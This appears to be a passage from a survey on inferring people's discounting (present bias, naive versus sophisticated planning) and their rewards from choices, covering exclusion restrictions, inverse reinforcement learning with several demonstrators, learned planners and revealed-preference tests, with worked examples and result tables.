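Outside the laboratory, analysts rarely have people's forecasts, but they can sometimes use exclusion restrictions. In a study of demand for insecticide-treated bed nets, Aprajit Mahajan, Christian Michel and Alessandro Tarozzi obtained the three-period result for partially naive people that Abbring and colleagues mention.

Beliefs about malaria show how such a restriction could work. A family that expects more malaria has more to gain from treating its net with insecticide, but the treatment is no more trouble. In a three-period model, the analyst can infer βδ from how the family's second-period choice responds to its beliefs. Its first-period choice also depends on what it expects to do in the second, and therefore on β̂. But the analyst has to measure the beliefs, and they must not affect how the treatment itself feels. If a frightened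 family finds immediate relief in treating its net, the analyst will overestimate how much it cares about the future.

Abbring and colleagues also cite a 2019 result by Øystein Daljord and others about tasks with a *terminal action*, one that ends the task. In such tasks, an analyst can determine the weight on each delay without assuming that discounting follows a hyperbolic or any other formula. A terminal action is a useful reference point because nothing comes after it. Suppose leaving is worth 0, α = 1, and on the last day someone leaves 20 percent of the time in one state and 50 percent in another. Being able to choose is then worth −log 0.2, or 1.61, in the first state and 0.69 in the second. The analyst can compare these values with how hard the person tried to reach each state on earlier days.

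Schiraldi and Levy's *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that an analyst can separate time preferences from rewards under mild conditions if a person's past choices change their present rewards or options. For example, a diner who eats the last portion of a dish today can't have it tomorrow, so saving it is evidence of how much the diner values tomorrow's rewards. This holds for both exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounters, and the analyst may not even need to set one reward to zero in every state. The result assumes ideal data, and β and δ could still be hard to tell apart in a realistic sample.

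### Several environments or several people

An analyst can also compare people who want the same things but differ in patience. In an earlier example, someone who gave the next step a weight of 1/2 behaved the same way whether an action's rewards were −1 and then 4, or 3 and then −4. Someone with the same rewards and a weight of 0.9 would take the action 93 percent of the time in the first case and 35 percent in the second. If the analyst knows both weights and sees the two people take the action 73 and 93 percent of the time, the rewards x and y must satisfy

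x + 0.5y = 1 and x + 0.9y = 2.6

The only solution is x = −1 and y = 4.

In their 2021 paper on identifiability, Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for exponential discounters with a soft continuation. Two policies for the same rewards determine those rewards up to a constant if the discount factors or the environments differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of potential shaping. One policy alone determines the rewards only up to shaping by an arbitrary potential. A wrong reward function fits both policies only if shaping can produce it from the true rewards in both environments. Cao and colleagues' condition rules this out, except for reward functions that differ from the true one by a constant.

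The difference must also be large enough to measure. When the more patient person's weight is 0.9, an error of 0.1 in their log-odds changes the estimate of y by 0.25. If the weight were 0.55, the same error would change the estimate by 2.

Observing one person may be enough if the task has a last step, because the same rewards then affect choices made with different amounts of time remaining. Cao and colleagues prove that such choices determine the rewards up to a constant if the rewards don't change over time and the person's actions can lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. The analyst must again know the discount factor.

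*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies demonstrators with the same rewards but unknown discount factors. In a small simulated task with two demonstrators, the researchers found a different reward function that fitted the behaviour for every pair of discount factors they tried. About 40 percent of these reward functions carried over badly to new tasks. With three demonstrators, only the true discount factors fitted the behaviour, both in this task and in two others.

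A third demonstrator helps because each demonstrator adds an equation for every action in every state, but only one unknown value per state and one unknown discount factor. Yao and colleagues adapted a test from *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) to check whether any reward function solves the equations.

These results require exact choice probabilities from softmax planners. For demonstrators who make no errors, Yao and colleagues' method ranked the discount factors correctly but didn't recover their values. The assumption that different people want the same things is also strong. Observing one person in several environments avoids it, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, this may not help if the analyst knows nothing about how the person plans.

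### Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards

An analyst who already knows what someone wants in some tasks can use those tasks to learn how the person plans, then infer what the person wants in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated demonstrators on grids with seven reward squares. They trained a neural network on 7,000 grids with known rewards until it reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour on 1,000 other grids.

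For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate optimal planners or ordinary softmax planners instead of the actual demonstrator. They also tried an exact calculation that assumed near-optimal planning. They scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the best possible true reward the plan earned, in percent:

| Demonstrator | Learned planner | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes softmax | Exact, assumes near-optimal |
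|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 91.1 | 86.4 | 74.4 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 91.8 | 87.5 | 77.1 | 96.7 |
| Short horizon | 81.0 | 82.8 | 77.0 | 87.5 |
| Naive, noisy | 98.5 | 52.8 | 77.3 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 98.8 | 51.5 | 74.5 | 48.0 |
| Short horizon, noisy | 95.6 | 77.7 | 90.8 | 83.4 |

Among the networks, learning the planner helped most when the hyperbolic planners were noisy. Without noise, the exact calculation assumed the wrong kind of planning but still did better than the learned planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact calculation scored 98.1 percent and the learned planner 86.9. Shah and colleagues conclude that using an approximate network hurts performance far more than learning the bias helps. That conclusion doesn't fit the noisy demonstrators, for whom the learned planner did much better than the exact calculation.

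The scores may also make the inferred values look more accurate than they are. In these grids, a plan can earn nearly the maximum by going to the best square and staying there. A method that finds this square can score well even if it is wrong about how much the other squares are worth.

Shah and colleagues also tried to learn the planner and the rewards together, without known rewards. When they started with a network trained on optimal planners, the average score over all their demonstrators was 86.4 percent. When they started from scratch, it was 2.6 percent, so the estimates of what the demonstrators wanted were almost useless. Yet this version made the most accurate predictions of what the demonstrators would do. It correctly predicted 71.1 percent of the naive planner's moves on new grids, compared with 58.6 percent for the method with known rewards.

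With real people, it is hard to find tasks in which the analyst knows the rewards. An experimenter can pay people to reach a goal, but they may plan differently for pay than in their own lives. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Cerrone and co-authors' experiment supports this with its contrast between money and effort.

### Tests that need no formula

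Economists can sometimes tell naive from sophisticated choice without assuming any formula for discounting. *Revealed-preference* tests check only whether some stable ranking of the options could explain a set of choices.

Suppose someone stays at home when they could only rest at the gym. When they could also exercise there, they go to the gym but end up resting. A sophisticated planner could not behave this way, because it would foresee that it would end up resting, and its first choice showed that it prefers staying at home to resting at the gym. A naive planner could, because it would go to the gym expecting to exercise.

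Suppose someone goes to the gym when exercise is the only option there, but stays at home when they could also rest at the gym. A naive planner could not do this, because they prefer exercising to staying at home and would expect to exercise. A sophisticated planner could, because they would expect to rest. Neither conclusion depends on the size of the rewards or the shape of the discount function, but both assume that the person's rankings don't change between occasions and that they never choose by mistake.

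*Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023) develops general tests of this kind for both types of planner. The analyst sees what people do but not the plans they abandon. The tests check all the rankings that the choices imply for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

In 2021, Laura Blow, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford proposed a test that needs only one spending record for each consumer. It checks whether the record satisfies equations that describe the best choices of a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic consumer. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that this test is too lenient, because some records pass even though no such consumer would produce them. For example, if prices over three periods are 6, 2 and 1, every record with some consumption in each period passes. This casts doubt on Blow and colleagues' evidence that quasi-hyperbolic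 discounting helps to explain household spending. Echenique and Tserenjigmid's own tests require each person to make several choices from different sets of options, so they suit experiments better than surveys.

### What each kind of data can determine

| Data | What they can determine | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Early and late choices, with prices | β | The later money is worth the same whatever happens in between |
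| Demand for commitment | That the person expects to choose badly | The person has no other reason to restrict their options |
| Forecasts and later choices | β̂, once β is known | Wrong forecasts come only from misjudging β |
| Variables that affect only the future | βδ, and sometimes β, δ and β̂ separately | The variable doesn't change the present reward |
| Several environments or people | Rewards, up to a constant | The rewards are the same, and the analyst knows how people plan |
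| Tasks with known rewards | How the person plans | The person plans the same way in other tasks |
| Choices from different sets of options | Whether the person could be naive or sophisticated | Rankings are stable and choices contain no mistakes |

To learn what someone values as well as how they plan, an analyst usually has to combine several kinds of data. Suppose a person with a gym membership has β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Exercising has an immediate cost c of 16 and later benefits e worth 30, and the person states prices in money that will change hands later. A day ahead, they would pay up to 30 − 16 = 14 to make sure that they exercise. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1 to them, so they would do it only for a payment of at least 2. The analyst then knows that

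e − c = 14 and e − c/β = −2

Many combinations satisfy both equations, including β = 0.8 with a cost of 64 and benefits of 78. If the same person's wages for tedious work show that β is 0.5, the cost must be 16 and the benefits 30. The person's forecast of their own choice at the gym then shows whether they foresee their present bias. A naive person expects that they would still pay 14 to exercise, while a sophisticated one expects to ask to be paid 2. The estimates of cost and benefits assume that the person is as present-biased about exercise as about tedious work. If β for exercise were 0.6, the same two prices would imply a cost of 24 and benefits of 38.
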